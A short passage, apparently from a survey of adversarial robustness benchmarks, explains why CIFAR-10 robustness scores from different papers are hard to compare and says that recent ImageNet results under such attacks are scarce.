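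Scores from different papers are not safe to compare. Kaufmann and colleagues report 39.8 and 41.5 for CIFAR-10 networks trained on L∞ noise of 8/255. Dai and colleagues' corresponding network averages 51.4 on the same eight attacks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. A gap of ten points is larger than most improvements reported for new defences, so a developer should rerun the baseline with the same code and settings as the new method.

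Newer scores for full ImageNet are scarce. The 2025 results above are for CIFAR-10, *LAION-C* uses random distortions, and *DecisionRobust* tests question-answering models. The 2023 table therefore still seems to be the main source of scores for ImageNet classifiers under these attacks. Its rankings predate several generations of vision models.
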